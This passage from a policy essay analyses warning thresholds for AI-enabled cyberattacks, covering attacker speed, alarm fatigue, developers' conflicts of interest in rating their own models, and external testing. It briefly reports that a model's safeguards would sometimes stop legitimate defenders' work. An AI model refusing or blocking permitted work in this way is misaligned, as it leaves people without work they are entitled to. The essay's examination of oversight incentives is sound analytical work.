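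Once an intruder is inside, the response has to be faster still. The FBI reported in November that in some ARTEX intrusions, the attacker went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The Dutch volunteers who took 19 hours to begin responding would have been far too late against such an attacker. The FBI notes that ARTEX is noisy enough to trigger alerts but fast enough that defenders have little time to coordinate, so an organisation has to decide in advance which machines its software may isolate without human approval.

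Announcements of new models come weeks or months before the attacks, which still leaves time for measures of this kind. But that warning doesn't help a company whose management needs a quarter to approve the change. Managers could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance how to respond to each signal, so that staff only have to carry out the plan when it arrives.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many false alarms stop responding, and this can reverse the case for a low threshold. In the table above, the low threshold with the cheap measure cost 248, compared with 290 for the high one. If 76 false alarms lead staff to ignore half of all signals, they act 44 times and prevent only six of the 20 attack waves. The total cost then rises to 324, which is more than the high threshold costs if staff act on all its signals.

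Organisations can avoid much of this by automating the response to weak signals. A server set to update automatically will install updates no matter how many warnings there are. Managers would then hear only about the signals that require a major decision. But automation also produces false alarms. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defenders' work. Users who are interrupted too often may switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

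Governments can't automate their warnings in this way. British organisations heard much the same advice in April, June and December. Busy managers have little reason to read the next warning if the last one contained no new instructions. Agencies should therefore probably save their strongest language for when they want organisations to do something different, as with the December instruction to redo old risk assessments.

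### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer that declares its model dangerous has to delay or restrict a product, while most of the damage from misuse would fall on other people. Suppose a delay costs the developer 8 and would prevent an attack that causes a loss of 20, of which only 5 would fall on the developer. Society should want the delay if the probability of the attack is above 40 percent. The developer would lose more from the delay than from the attack, so delaying isn't worthwhile for it even if the attack is certain.

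Vague thresholds make this conflict worse. Zvi observes that developers increasingly run many tests and then make a holistic judgement. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. If OpenAI had decided in September that "many" hardened systems meant more systems than it had tested, nobody outside the company could have shown that it was wrong.

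Developers have so far behaved better than this incentive would suggest. OpenAI applied its highest label and delayed parts of the model's development and release, and Zvi himself finds the three largest developers' practical decisions reasonable to date. One explanation is that reputational damage or the prospect of regulation makes a developer's own share of the loss larger than 5 in 20. Another is that a dangerous model is also impressive, so announcing the danger advertises the model. The wish to advertise could produce false alarms, which would be a reason to distrust the label even when it seems to go against the company's interests.

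It is better for outsiders to test models alongside developers than to replace them as judges. Developers can test a model months before anyone else, and that lead time would be lost without them. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on independent external testing for hacking. Such tests are a stronger check if the testers can publish without the developer's approval and the developer has to explain any decision that goes against their findings.

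### Warnings that look false because they worked

If defenders act on a warning and the attacks fail, the warning will look like a false alarm and distort the record that analysts use to set thresholds. In the invented record above, the low threshold produced 12 hits. If defenders had prevented all the damage in six of those cases, an analyst who counted only damage would record six hits and 82 false alarms. The noise-to-signal ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, and the analyst might raise the threshold or drop an indicator that had been working well.

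Analysts can judge a warning better if they count attempted attacks as well as breaches, because a failed attempt also shows that the warning was right. They can also compare organisations that acted on a warning with those that didn't. If 2 percent of those that acted and 10 percent of those that didn't were later breached, the warning probably helped. But organisations that follow advice tend to be more careful, so the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. An agency that can't contact everyone at once could avoid this bias by choosing at random whom to warn first, then comparing the two groups before it warns the rest.

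The argument is also a convenient excuse, because anyone who issues a bad warning can claim that it prevented the harm. That claim is plausible only if there are signs that defenders changed something and that attackers tried to attack. If almost nobody had patched faster after the June warning and no attacks had followed, the warning would have been wrong.
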